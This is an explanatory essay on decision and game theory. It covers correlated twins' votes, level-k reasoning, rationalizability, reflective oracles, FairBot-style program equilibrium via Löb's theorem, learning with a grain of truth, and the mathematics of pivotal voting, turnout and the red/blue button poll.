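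How a tie is broken matters a great deal for the twins, though not for the man in Damascus, provided that nobody has predicted how he will break it. If each twin votes yes with an independent probability of 0.6, each can expect 6. But suppose a shared habit makes them break ties the same way, with a 60% chance of yes. Then they either both vote yes and get 6 or both vote no and get nothing, so each can expect only 3.6. Neither twin has a causal reason to do anything about this, because with p at 0.6 she expects 6 from either vote.

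Each agent could expect a higher payoff, 6.4, if both independently voted yes with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. Hofstadter would presumably recommend this. But an agent who thinks her twin is 80% likely to vote yes can get 8 on average by voting no, so under the causal rule neither would follow his advice.

### Level-k reasoning

All these models require the agents to do a lot of calculating. Economists in the 1990s developed a simpler model, level-k reasoning, to describe how people play games they have not seen before. It ends the regress by limiting how many steps of reasoning each person takes. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and perhaps chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses her best reply. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

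In the one-suffices vote, suppose level-0 players vote yes half the time. A level-1 player's estimate is then 0.5, which is below 0.6, so she votes yes. A level-2 player expects a yes and votes no, a level-3 player expects a no and votes yes, and the votes keep alternating at higher levels. In the both-needed vote, 0.5 is above 2/7, so players at every level above 0 vote yes. If level-0 players voted yes only 20% of the time, players at every higher level would vote no. As in Skyrms's model, the result can depend on where the reasoning is assumed to start.

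A level-k player always has a definite estimate of the other player's choice because she assumes that the other player thinks exactly one step less than she does. Scott Buresh reasoned roughly like a level-1 player when he used his own inclination to predict the other players in Hofstadter's game.

This assumption may be reasonable about a stranger, but it is false about a twin. If both twins are at level 1, both vote yes and get 6. If both are at level 2, each expects the other to stop at level 1 and vote yes, so both vote no and get nothing, even though they have thought further. In the both-needed vote, twins at level 2 or above predict each other correctly, but only because players at every level from 1 upwards vote the same way.

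In another version of the model, a player thinks the others are spread across all the levels below hers. This may be more realistic, but she still assumes that nobody thinks as far as she does. An agent who knows she has a twin can't believe that. If she tries to reproduce all of her twin's reasoning, including the twin's attempt to predict her, she has no natural place to stop. Similarly, two computer programs that each ran the other to the end before answering would never answer.

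## Theorems on when mutual prediction can succeed

Level-k reasoning ends the regress by assuming that the other agent thinks one step less. Twins can't assume this, but complete knowledge of each other's rationality can sometimes take its place. In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out how much such knowledge settles. It settles the costly-favour vote but not the other two.

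### What shared knowledge of rationality rules out

Suppose both agents choose the best option given their estimates, each believes that the other does, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. The options an agent could then choose are called *rationalizable*. To find them, we first delete every option that is not a best reply to any estimate. We then delete any option that is a best reply only to estimates that give some probability to a deleted option, and repeat until no more can be deleted.

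In the costly-favour vote, the first round deletes yes. In the both-needed vote, yes is the best reply when p is above 2/7 and no when p is below it, so both options survive. Both also survive in the one-suffices vote, where the threshold is 0.6. In these two votes, then, an agent who knows only that rationality is common knowledge can't rule out any estimate from 0 to 1.

In the one-suffices vote, one twin, Ann, can vote no because she expects the other, Beth, to vote yes. She expects this because she thinks Beth expects her to vote no, and so on without end. If Beth reasons the same way about Ann, both vote no and get nothing. Each twin's beliefs are consistent and treat both twins as rational, but each is wrong about what the other believes and how she will vote. Rationalizability permits this because it requires each agent's beliefs to be internally consistent, but doesn't require the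 two agents' beliefs to be consistent with each other.

### Knowing each other's estimates

In 1995, Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two agents' estimates of each other's choices form a Nash equilibrium if each agent knows both agents' payoffs, that the other is rational, and the other's estimate of her choice. Knowing the other's estimate is a weaker requirement than knowing what the other will choose.

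To prove this, suppose Ann thinks Beth might vote yes. Ann knows that Beth is rational and knows Beth's estimate of Ann's vote, so voting yes must be a best reply to that estimate. The same holds for any other vote Ann thinks Beth might cast, and it holds with the names reversed. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, except that each agent's uncertainty about the other replaces the other's randomising.

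In the one-suffices vote, if Ann thinks that Beth could vote either way, both votes must be equally good for Beth, so Beth's estimate of Ann must be 0.6. Beth then thinks that Ann could vote either way, so Ann's estimate of Beth must also be 0.6. Otherwise, both are certain that Ann will vote alone, or both are certain that Beth will. If the twins have the same estimate of each other, that estimate must be 0.6. In the both-needed vote, the shared estimate could be 0, 2/7 or 1, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

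In the one-suffices vote, the 0.6 describes only Ann's uncertainty, and Beth may already have decided to vote no. If Ann has also decided to vote no, they will get nothing, even though their estimates are in equilibrium.

For two agents, the theorem requires each to know the other's estimate, but it doesn't require common knowledge of rationality. Correlated twins may not know each other's estimates. In the earlier both-needed vote, an agent who leaned yes had an estimate of 0.9, and an agent who leaned no had an estimate of 0.025. Neither estimate is 0, 2/7 or 1, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent who leans yes is only about 90% confident that her twin leans yes too, and so doesn't know her twin's estimate. To know it, she would need direct access to her twin's reasoning.

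### Why a perfect predictor cannot play

Two computer programs could have that access if each could read the other's code. In 1987, the economist Ken Binmore considered games in which the players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) and exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes his conclusion that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly if it only watches, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

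The one-suffices vote shows why. Suppose someone had written a program, Forecast, that could take the code of any two voting programs and always work out correctly how each would vote against the other. We could then write a voting program that follows these steps:

1. Read the other program's code.
2. Run Forecast to find out how the other program will vote.
3. Vote no if the forecast is yes, and vote yes if the forecast is no.

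Suppose two copies of this program face each other. If the forecast is that the second copy will vote yes, the first copy votes no. The second copy does the same, so it also votes no and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of no fails in the same way. We assumed that Forecast is right about every program, so it cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing used one to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

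Faster computers would not help. Fallenstein and colleagues consider giving the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will stop. A program with this device can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict other programs that have it. An agent may therefore be able to predict someone with less computing power, but this doesn't help her predict a twin, who always has the same amount as she does.

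The argument rules out only a method that gives a definite prediction and is right about *every* program of its own kind. It allows a program to predict correctly that its copy will vote yes in the both-needed vote. It also allows probabilistic predictions.

### Learning from earlier votes

Agents who cannot calculate each other's choices might learn to predict them from experience. Suppose Ann and Beth hold the same vote repeatedly, and each sees the results. Repetition gives them more evidence, but it also changes the decision problem, because Ann's vote today can influence Beth's vote tomorrow. A causal agent may then have a reason to vote yes even in the costly-favour vote. We can still ask whether the twins will learn to predict each other.

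Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a hopeful answer in 1993. In their model, each agent begins with credences about the other's strategy, a complete plan for how to vote after any possible series of results. She updates these credences by Bayes' theorem and always does what is best for her in the long run, given what she currently believes. The crucial assumption is that her initial credences contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the other agent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such agents will eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

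The proof depends on a limit to how often an agent with a grain of truth can be badly wrong. Suppose Beth's strategy is always to vote yes, and Ann initially gives that strategy a probability of one in a thousand. The probability Ann gives to any run of yes votes is then at least one in a thousand. Each time she thinks a yes is no more likely than a no, the probability she has given to the whole run falls by at least half. Ten halvings would take it below one in a thousand, so this can happen at most nine times. Her forecasts must eventually become accurate, and the best reply to an accurate forecast is close to the best reply to what the other agent will do.

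However, it is hard to give both agents a grain of truth at once. Ann's credences have to cover Beth's strategy, which is a best reply to Beth's credences, which have to cover Ann's strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which this works. Each agent thinks the other will cooperate until some particular round, which may never come, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. An agent with these beliefs does best by cooperating until she thinks the other is likely enough to defect soon, and defecting from then on. The other agent considers this strategy possible, so each agent's beliefs cover what the other does. Eventually, either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

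The example fails if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. The best strategy for an agent who might be facing tit-for-tat can be one that is not on the list, so the other agent has given it no probability. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, since the best strategy against a range of strategies usually needs to be more sophisticated than any of them.

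John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general. Suppose each agent can learn to predict a wide range of strategies, and that if the range includes one strategy, it also includes others that are equally simple. Then in many games, if both agents play best replies, at least one of them uses a strategy that the other cannot learn to predict.

The one-suffices vote illustrates the idea if the agents care only about the current round. For any predictable strategy that Ann might use, an equally simple strategy for Beth is to vote exactly as Ann's strategy would, which is what we would expect from a twin. Every vote Ann casts is then a mistake, since she should vote no when Beth votes yes and yes when Beth votes no. If Ann can learn to predict Beth's strategy, she will eventually foresee each mistake, so she can't keep making them if she always chooses her best reply.

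In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in games resembling matching pennies, rational players' forecasts of each other must be substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning rule they use. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young assumed that the payoffs vary slightly at random and that the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Because of this variation, a rational player is almost never exactly indifferent, so she nearly always makes a definite choice. If the players could predict these choices, one of them would have a reason to choose differently.

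Exact twins who never randomise have a similar problem in a repeated one-suffices vote. Suppose each uses the other's share of yes votes so far as her estimate, and again cares only about the current round. Both vote yes when the share is below 0.6 and no when it is above 0.6. Over time, the share settles at 0.6, so the estimate is right on average, but it is wrong by at least 0.4 in every round. Each twin gets an average of 3.6, like the twins who shared a habit of breaking ties. They may notice that their votes always match, but neither can use this to predict the other's next vote unless she already knows her own.

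### An oracle that can randomise

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the diagonal argument by using probabilities. They imagine a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number. The program can itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the number and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

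Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some reflective oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions. Nash used the same kind of theorem to prove that equilibria exist. The oracle's answers determine how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers are allowed. The theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers leads to behaviour that allows those same answers.

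They then build a causal agent that uses the oracle. First, we rescale her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The agent has a helper program that outputs 1 with the following probability:

(expected utility of yes − expected utility of no + 1) / 2

This is above 1/2 exactly when voting yes is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, and votes yes if the answer is yes. The calculation is causal because it changes the agent's own vote and leaves the other agent's program as it is.

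In the one-suffices vote, we divide the payoffs by 10. If the twin votes yes with probability s, voting yes is worth 0.6 and voting no is worth s, so the helper outputs 1 with probability 0.8 − s/2. This probability is exactly 1/2 only when s is 0.6. The oracle can then answer at random, and it is consistent if it answers yes 60% of the time. Other values of s lead to contradictions. If s were 0.5, the probability would be 0.55, so the oracle would have to answer yes and the agent would be certain to vote yes. Her twin asks the same question and would also be certain to vote yes, so s would have to be 1. But if s were 1, the probability would be 0.3, so the oracle would have to answer no and the twin would vote no.

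Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. Twins in the both-needed vote would both vote yes with one oracle and both vote no with another. The oracle determines which equilibrium they reach, as the starting probabilities did in Skyrms's model, and nothing in the agents' reasoning explains why they have one oracle and not another. The theorem also assumes that the oracle answers each question independently, even when two agents ask the same one. Twins in the one-suffices vote would therefore match only 52% of the time, so this does not model agents whose choices are strongly correlated.

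Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to supply the missing grain of truth. They considered the collection of all strategies that a program with access to such an oracle could follow. This collection includes every strategy that an ordinary program could follow, as well as best replies for agents who are uncertain which strategy in the collection they face. These best replies are in the collection because an agent can let the oracle break ties at random. Best replies that never randomise also exist, but they are typically outside the collection.

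A grain of truth is enough only if the agents know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who are playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. Each could easily do better, but each began with a strong belief that departing from its routine would mean getting nothing ever again, so neither tries anything else or learns that the belief is wrong. The agents do approach a Nash equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*, which makes them explore by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

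This left open the problem Kalai and Lehrer originally posed, about agents who know the game and always choose what is best given their beliefs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, acknowledge in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper had not stated or proved a solution entirely correctly. They supply a solution and show that such agents converge to approximate Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) introduces a variant, the reflective universal inductor, which can also provide a grain of truth.

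Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate a reflective oracle, although no computer could contain one. The program searches through partial lists of answers, extending a list while it remains consistent and backtracking when it doesn't. Every answer eventually settles close to its final value, but the program can't detect when this has happened, so an agent with a deadline would not know whether to trust the current answer. Two agents also need approximations to the same oracle. Twins who run the same search will have this, which is one way being alike helps them, but strangers who search in different orders might end up with different oracles and predict each other wrongly.

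### Programs that prove things about each other

A second way around the diagonal argument is to let programs look for proofs about each other. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then votes. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a *program equilibrium*.

In a simple equilibrium for the costly-favour vote, both players submit a program that votes yes if the other program's code is identical to its own, and no otherwise. Each player then gets 1. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0, because the other program votes no. But the arrangement is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy would make both programs vote no.

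*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which votes yes if it can prove that the other program will vote yes against it, and votes no otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. If everything provable in this system is true, no other program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never votes yes when the other program votes no.

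It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each seems to be waiting for the other to commit itself, so we might expect both searches to fail. In fact, both programs vote yes. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955:

*If the system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", then it can prove A.*

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then A is true".
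2. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of A.
3. We assumed that the system can prove that A is true if A is provable. So it can prove that if L is provable, then A is true.
4. That is L itself, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and A follows.

Let Ann and Beth each submit a FairBot, and let A be the claim that both programs vote yes. If there is a proof of A, then there is a proof that Ann's program votes yes and a proof that Beth's does. Each program will find the proof about the other and vote yes, so A will be true. The system can establish all of this from the two programs' code, so it can prove "if A is provable, then A is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove A. Both programs then find the proofs they need and vote yes.

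The two programs do not have to be identical, or even to use the same programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that they can also use different systems of axioms, provided that these have enough in common.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. He reports seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists guess what two such programs do, and all of them, like him, were wrong at first. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that both programs vote yes if k is large enough, though the theorem doesn't give a threshold. The same general argument works for every k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in k, so for large k it fits within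 the k-character limit.

Critch extends this to any two programs that each vote yes whenever they find a proof that the other will. The limit on proof length has to grow quickly enough with the length of the other program's code, since proofs about longer programs are longer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check results of this kind line by line. Some of the outcomes still depend on an unanswered question about proof lengths.

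Programs can also cooperate without proofs. A design that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019 votes yes outright with a small probability, such as 10%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its vote. When two copies meet, they keep running each other until one votes yes outright, which takes about ten steps on average, and every program in the chain then copies that yes. Against this design, a player who submits a program that always votes no gets an average of only 0.2.

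FairBot votes yes against a program that always votes yes, even though it could get 2 by voting no. Binmore would have disliked this weakness, since he thought that rational players should be able to exploit bad play. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids it by also requiring a proof that the other program would vote no against one that always votes no. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

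Critch thinks FairBot poses a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and display their votes at the same moment. One FairBot cannot vote no while the other votes yes. But neither displayed vote affects the other, so a causal theorist might say that each should display no.

A causal theorist can reply that it matters who is deciding, and when. A player who chooses which program to submit does influence the other program, because the other program reads her code. If the other player has submitted FairBot, she gets 1 by submitting FairBot and at most 0 by submitting a program that votes no, so under the causal rule she should submit FairBot. The disagreement is only about a program that is already running, and it is the same disagreement about timing that arose over commitments. None of this helps twins in separate rooms, who can't read or rewrite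 each other. As Duclaux and colleagues note, if the programs get no information about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing a vote, and the only equilibrium in the costly-favour vote is for both to vote no.

In the both-needed vote, a causal agent who had a proof that her twin would vote yes would want to vote yes too. FairBot's rule therefore suits her, and two programs that follow it get 10 each. If the programs instead vote no when they can prove that the other will vote no, and yes otherwise, the same argument from Löb's theorem shows that both vote no and get nothing, even though they vote yes by default. The equilibrium they reach therefore depends on whether they search for a proof that the other will vote yes or a proof that it will vote no.

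One possible program for the one-suffices vote votes no if it can prove that the other program will vote yes, and votes yes otherwise. If two copies of this program could find such proofs, both would vote no and the proofs would be false. So neither finds one, and both vote yes and get 6. Neither program can prove that the other will vote yes, even though it will, and a player who somehow learned this in time would do better to vote no.

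### When the better predictor gets less

Successful prediction doesn't always benefit the predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game that Vladimir Slepnev proposed in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

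One player is human, and the other is a machine that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know exactly how the machine works, but she has heard that it predicts people very well. She expects it to predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, since any larger number would get it nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein are uncomfortable with this result. Their machine follows updateless decision theory, which is closely related to functional decision theory. But a causal agent that could predict the human's number would also write 1, because it has no better reply to the human's 9.

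The machine's ability to predict the human's choice costs it money only because she knows about it. If she had thought she was playing against an ordinary person and written 5, the machine could have written 5 as well. The machine could also do better if she knew it would write 5 whatever she did, but then it would have to ignore its prediction.

The one-suffices vote gives a poor predictor the same advantage. If Ann votes no, confident that Beth will foresee it, Beth's best reply is to vote yes, so Ann gets 10 and Beth gets 6. This fails if both players try it. When twins play the number game and each writes 9, expecting the other to foresee it and give way, the numbers add up to 18 and neither gets anything.

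## Large elections: deciding votes, turnout and polls

An agent voting with one other person needs to estimate only the chance that the other votes yes, but in a larger election she needs credences about how many others will. If she cares only about the result, the most important of these is her credence that the others will split evenly. Her vote is then pivotal, meaning that it changes the result given how everyone else votes. If one side has a clear lead, the result is the same whatever she does.

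### Two kinds of correlation

Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol decide on a motion by majority. Carol's vote decides the outcome only if Ann and Beth disagree. If she thinks each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the other, the chance that they disagree is 0.5. But if all three had the same training, and any two of them vote the same way with probability 0.9, that chance is only 0.1.

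If Carol follows causal decision theory, she has to take into account the correlation between Ann's and Beth's votes, because her own vote can't affect it. She ignores only the evidence that her vote gives about theirs. If she gains 10 when the motion passes and loses 4 by voting yes, a yes vote isn't worth it. It raises the motion's chance of passing by 0.1, which adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to her expected gain, less than the 4 she loses.

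An evidential agent in Carol's position uses both correlations. The motion passes with probability 0.95 given that she votes yes and 0.05 given that she votes no. The difference is worth 9 to her, so she votes yes.

Voters' choices can be correlated even if the voters have never met. Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, quotes an example from Robert Aumann in which everyone knows that two players went to the same business school, but a third player does not know what the school teaches. She thinks the other two will probably act alike, but she can't guess how. Aumann represents such knowledge with signals from outside the game, as in a correlated equilibrium.

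In *Intrinsic correlation in games*, Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008) identify the players' beliefs about the game itself as another source of correlation. Each player has beliefs about what the others will do, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Carol might think that Ann and Beth either both expect the motion to pass or both expect it to fail. She then thinks their votes are correlated because their beliefs are correlated, even if each decides alone. Brandenburger and Friedenberg call this *intrinsic* correlation.

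The correlation has to start somewhere, however. Brandenburger shows that if each player acts only on her own signal, and the signals are independent, the players' choices are independent too. He also shows that some patterns require more than shared signals. Suppose Ann and Beth each toss a coin in private before voting, and an observer believes the following:

- If both coins land heads, they never both vote yes.
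- If only Ann's lands heads, Ann never votes no while Beth votes yes.
- If only Beth's lands heads, Beth never votes no while Ann votes yes.
- If both land tails, they sometimes both vote yes.

No plans made before the tosses could produce this pattern. If both would vote yes on tails, the second and third conditions require both to vote yes on heads as well, which the first condition forbids. To produce the pattern, Ann and Beth would have to communicate after seeing their coins or use a physical device that ordinary voters lack. A shared background can therefore explain much matching between votes, but not every pattern an observer might believe in.

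An agent's beliefs also don't always determine her vote. Du (2012), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Higher Order Beliefs about Play*, studies equilibria in which players with the same beliefs at every level always act the same way. Most correlated equilibria can arise this way, but in almost all two-player games, Nash equilibria in which the players randomise cannot. In the one-suffices vote, an agent whose estimate is 0.6 might vote either way with the same beliefs.

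### The chance of a tie

Suppose n other people vote, where n is even, and each votes yes independently with a known probability p. The chance of a tie is the number of ways to divide the voters into two equal groups, multiplied by the probability of each division:

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2)

When p is 0.5, this probability is close to √(2/(πn)). With a million other voters, it is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

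If p is 0.51 instead, we multiply this figure by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^500,000, and the chance of a tie falls to about 10^−90, which is small enough to ignore. This is because Yes has an expected lead of 20,000 votes, and random variation typically moves the lead by only about 1,000.

Nobody knows p to within one point before a real election, so neither figure is a sensible estimate. A voter should average over the values p might take. If she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, every number of yes votes from 0 to n is equally likely too, so the chance of a tie is 1/(n + 1). If she is sure that p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and considers all values in that range equally likely, her credence is spread over half the range and so is twice as dense. The chance of a tie is then about 2/n, or 2 in a million.

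In general, if f(0.5) is the density of her credence at an even split, the approximation is:

P(tie) ≈ f(0.5) / n

This works for large n if her credence is spread smoothly around 0.5. Her uncertainty about p already makes the other votes correlated from her point of view. If the first thousand ballots were 60% yes, she would expect more yes votes among the rest. Someone who treats each voter as a fair coin leaves out this correlation and, in this example, overestimates her chance of being pivotal by a factor of 400.

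With four times as many voters, the chance of a tie halves in the coin model but falls to a quarter if p is unknown. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared these predictions with American and European election results. They found that the chance of a deciding vote falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, so the coin model predicts too many close results in large electorates.

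### The turnout paradox

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that such small probabilities make voting hard to explain. Suppose victory for her side is worth $1,000 to a voter, and going to the polls costs her $10 worth of time. With a 2 in a million chance of being pivotal, her vote is worth a fifth of a cent to her. Victory would have to be worth $5 million before she had a selfish reason to go. (If a coin toss settles ties, her vote can either break a tie or create one. Each changes her side's chance of winning by a half, so the total is about the same.)

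But Downs also saw that if everyone reasons this way and stays at home, a single vote will decide the election. A voter has to estimate how many others will vote, while they are estimating the same thing about her and each other.

Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal modelled turnout as a game in the 1980s. Two groups of citizens support opposite sides, and each citizen either votes for her own side or stays at home. If the groups are the same size and voting is the same moderate burden for everyone, then everyone voting can be an equilibrium, even in a very large electorate. Each citizen expects an exact tie, which gives her side an even chance of winning. If she stayed at home, her side would lose by one vote. The equilibrium is fragile because one extra member on either side would break the tie.

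In a 1985 model, citizens are uncertain about each other's costs of voting. For example, suppose each side has 500,000 supporters, victory is worth $1,000 to each of them, and the cost of voting is spread evenly from $0 to $20. If people expect half the electorate to vote, the chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 1,250, so a vote is worth 80 cents and only the 4% whose costs are below that will vote. But if people expect a turnout of 4%, a vote is worth about $2, and about 10% will vote. Expected and actual turnout match only at about 7.5%.

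This is similar to the one-suffices vote, because each person has more reason to vote if she expects others not to. The example also assumes that both sides have equal support, which makes a tie unusually likely. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that in large electorates, turnout falls until almost nobody votes except people for whom voting is no burden or is rewarding in itself.

Causal decision theory allows voters to care about benefits to other people. If victory for the better side would be worth an average of $1,000 to each of a million citizens, its total value is a billion dollars, and a 2 in a million chance of securing it is worth $2,000. Aaron Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that this could make voting rational even in very large elections. The chance of being pivotal shrinks as the population grows, but the number of people who benefit grows at the same rate. The voter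 has to be fairly confident about which side is better, because if she is wrong, she has the same chance of doing equally great harm.

### What election records show

A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide it. A vote can do so only if the voter's state is tied and the national result depends on that state. They calculated both probabilities from state polls and allowed for errors in the forecasts. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

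If a voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote and would gain $1,000 from the right result, she has a selfish reason to vote only if voting costs her less than about $0.00002. Yet more than half of eligible Americans vote in presidential elections. Most of them must either care about something other than their own gain from changing the result or greatly overestimate their influence.

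Smaller elections are a fairer test of the models. Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro (2008) applied a pivotal-voter model to local Texas referendums on allowing alcohol sales, which often had few enough eligible voters for a single vote to have a realistic chance of deciding the result. The model fitted turnout fairly well but predicted closer results than the referendums produced.

This is a serious failure, because in the model a close contest gives people their reason to vote. If one side is clearly ahead, turnout has to fall until the result is uncertain again. In Texas, many people voted even when one side won easily. Coate and Conlin had already modelled the same referendums with some success by assuming instead that citizens follow the turnout rule that would be best for their side if everyone on it followed the rule. This resembles Hofstadter's superrationality within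 each side, although people could follow such a rule out of duty, without believing that their own votes are evidence about anyone else's.

### Should similar voters count their votes together?

In 1977, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that, whatever figures were used, voting made no sense for someone who cared only about her own gain from deciding an election. He noted that people who warn against "throwing away" a vote on a small party face the same problem, since a vote for a large party almost never decides an election either. He thought an account of voters' reasoning needed a partly ethical principle based on more than the effect of a single vote.

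In 1991, the political scientist Robert Grafstein offered a more direct solution by explaining turnout with evidential decision theory. A supporter's decision to vote is evidence that other supporters like her will vote too. She can then compare the burden of voting with the chance that all of them together will change the result.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* reaches a similar conclusion for logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Its example is a million-voter election worth a billion dollars, which one side wins by 3% of the vote. If 50,000 of the winning voters voted for the same reason, they can regard themselves as having produced the billion dollars together. Arbital objects that on the causal view none of them made any difference, yet if the margin had been a single vote, each of about half a million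 winning voters could claim to have produced the whole billion.

A causal theorist can reply that voters must decide before they know the margin. With the earlier credences, one vote has a 2 in a million chance of being pivotal, so it is worth $2,000 to society. A group of 50,000 voters has about a 10% chance of changing the result, which is worth $100 million, or $2,000 per member. The group is 50,000 times as likely to change the result, but its members together also spend 50,000 times as much effort on voting. An agent who cares equally about everyone therefore gets the same answer from either calculation.

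The two calculations differ for a selfish voter. If her side's victory is worth $1,000 to her, a 10% chance of securing it is worth $100, well above her own $10 cost, and she ignores the costs to the other 49,999 voters. The calculations also differ when everyone knows that one side is ahead by 30,000 votes, because one vote can't change the result but 50,000 might.

But the correlation may extend to opponents. Suppose a voter is considering staying home because it is raining. If she goes anyway, this is evidence that others with the same attitude to rain will go too, including many who support the other side. If 50,000 supporters and 50,000 opponents go with her, her side gains nothing. If 50,000 supporters and 46,000 opponents go, the net gain of 4,000 votes has about a 0.8% chance of changing the result. That chance is worth $8 to her, less than the cost of going.

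It would be a coincidence if the two groups cancelled exactly, and a voter probably has more in common with her own side. How much more depends on why she is hesitating. If her party's candidate bores her, her decision to vote anyway is evidence about what that party's other supporters will do, but very weak evidence about its opponents. To use the argument, she needs to know how many people share her reason and how they would vote, and she can't learn either from election results. An experiment on the "voter's illusion" found that people do infer others' votes from their own, but it didn't show that their inferences are accurate.

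A causal agent can use her own reluctance to vote as evidence before she decides. If rain makes her reluctant, she may infer that others feel the same and that fewer people will vote. If she concludes that turnout will be half what she had expected, her chance of casting the deciding vote doubles from 2 to 4 in a million. Her similarity to the others therefore gives her a slight reason to vote when they stay home.

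### The red and blue buttons

In April 2026, the writer Tim Urban posted a voting problem on X, and it spread widely online. Everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If less than 50% press blue, only those who pressed red survive. The rule doesn't cover an exact tie, but this makes little difference to the argument.

Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces the problem to a Reddit poll from April 2023. It also reports that blue received 64.9% of 68,774 votes in a version with pills that August. In Urban's poll, blue received 57.9% of over 95,500 votes. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, reports that blue also won a poll by the YouTube star MrBeast four days later.

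If an agent cares only about her own survival, she doesn't need an estimate. Pressing red is never worse for her and is better if blue loses. Open Forum's *Them or us?* describes red as the choice that leads to "the Nash equilibrium", but there are many other equilibria, because nobody can do better by changing buttons whenever a blue majority is certain.

Soave argues that everyone should press red, because everyone would then survive and one person's choice has only a tiny chance of tipping a vote of 8 billion. One commenter quoted in The Tab's *The Red Button vs Blue Button dilemma is causing chaos on TikTok* (2026) replied that it is easier to get half of people to press blue than to get all of them to press red. This seems right, since "everyone" includes small children and people who misunderstand the rule. Some people will press blue, so an agent who cares about others has to consider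 whether she can save them.

### Is one blue vote worth the risk?

*To blue or not to blue?*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum, includes a calculation for 8 billion people who each have a known 0.5 probability of pressing red. The chance that one vote matters is then about 9 in a million. If the probability is 0.501, an even split is about 179 standard deviations from the expected result, and the chance that one vote matters is effectively zero.

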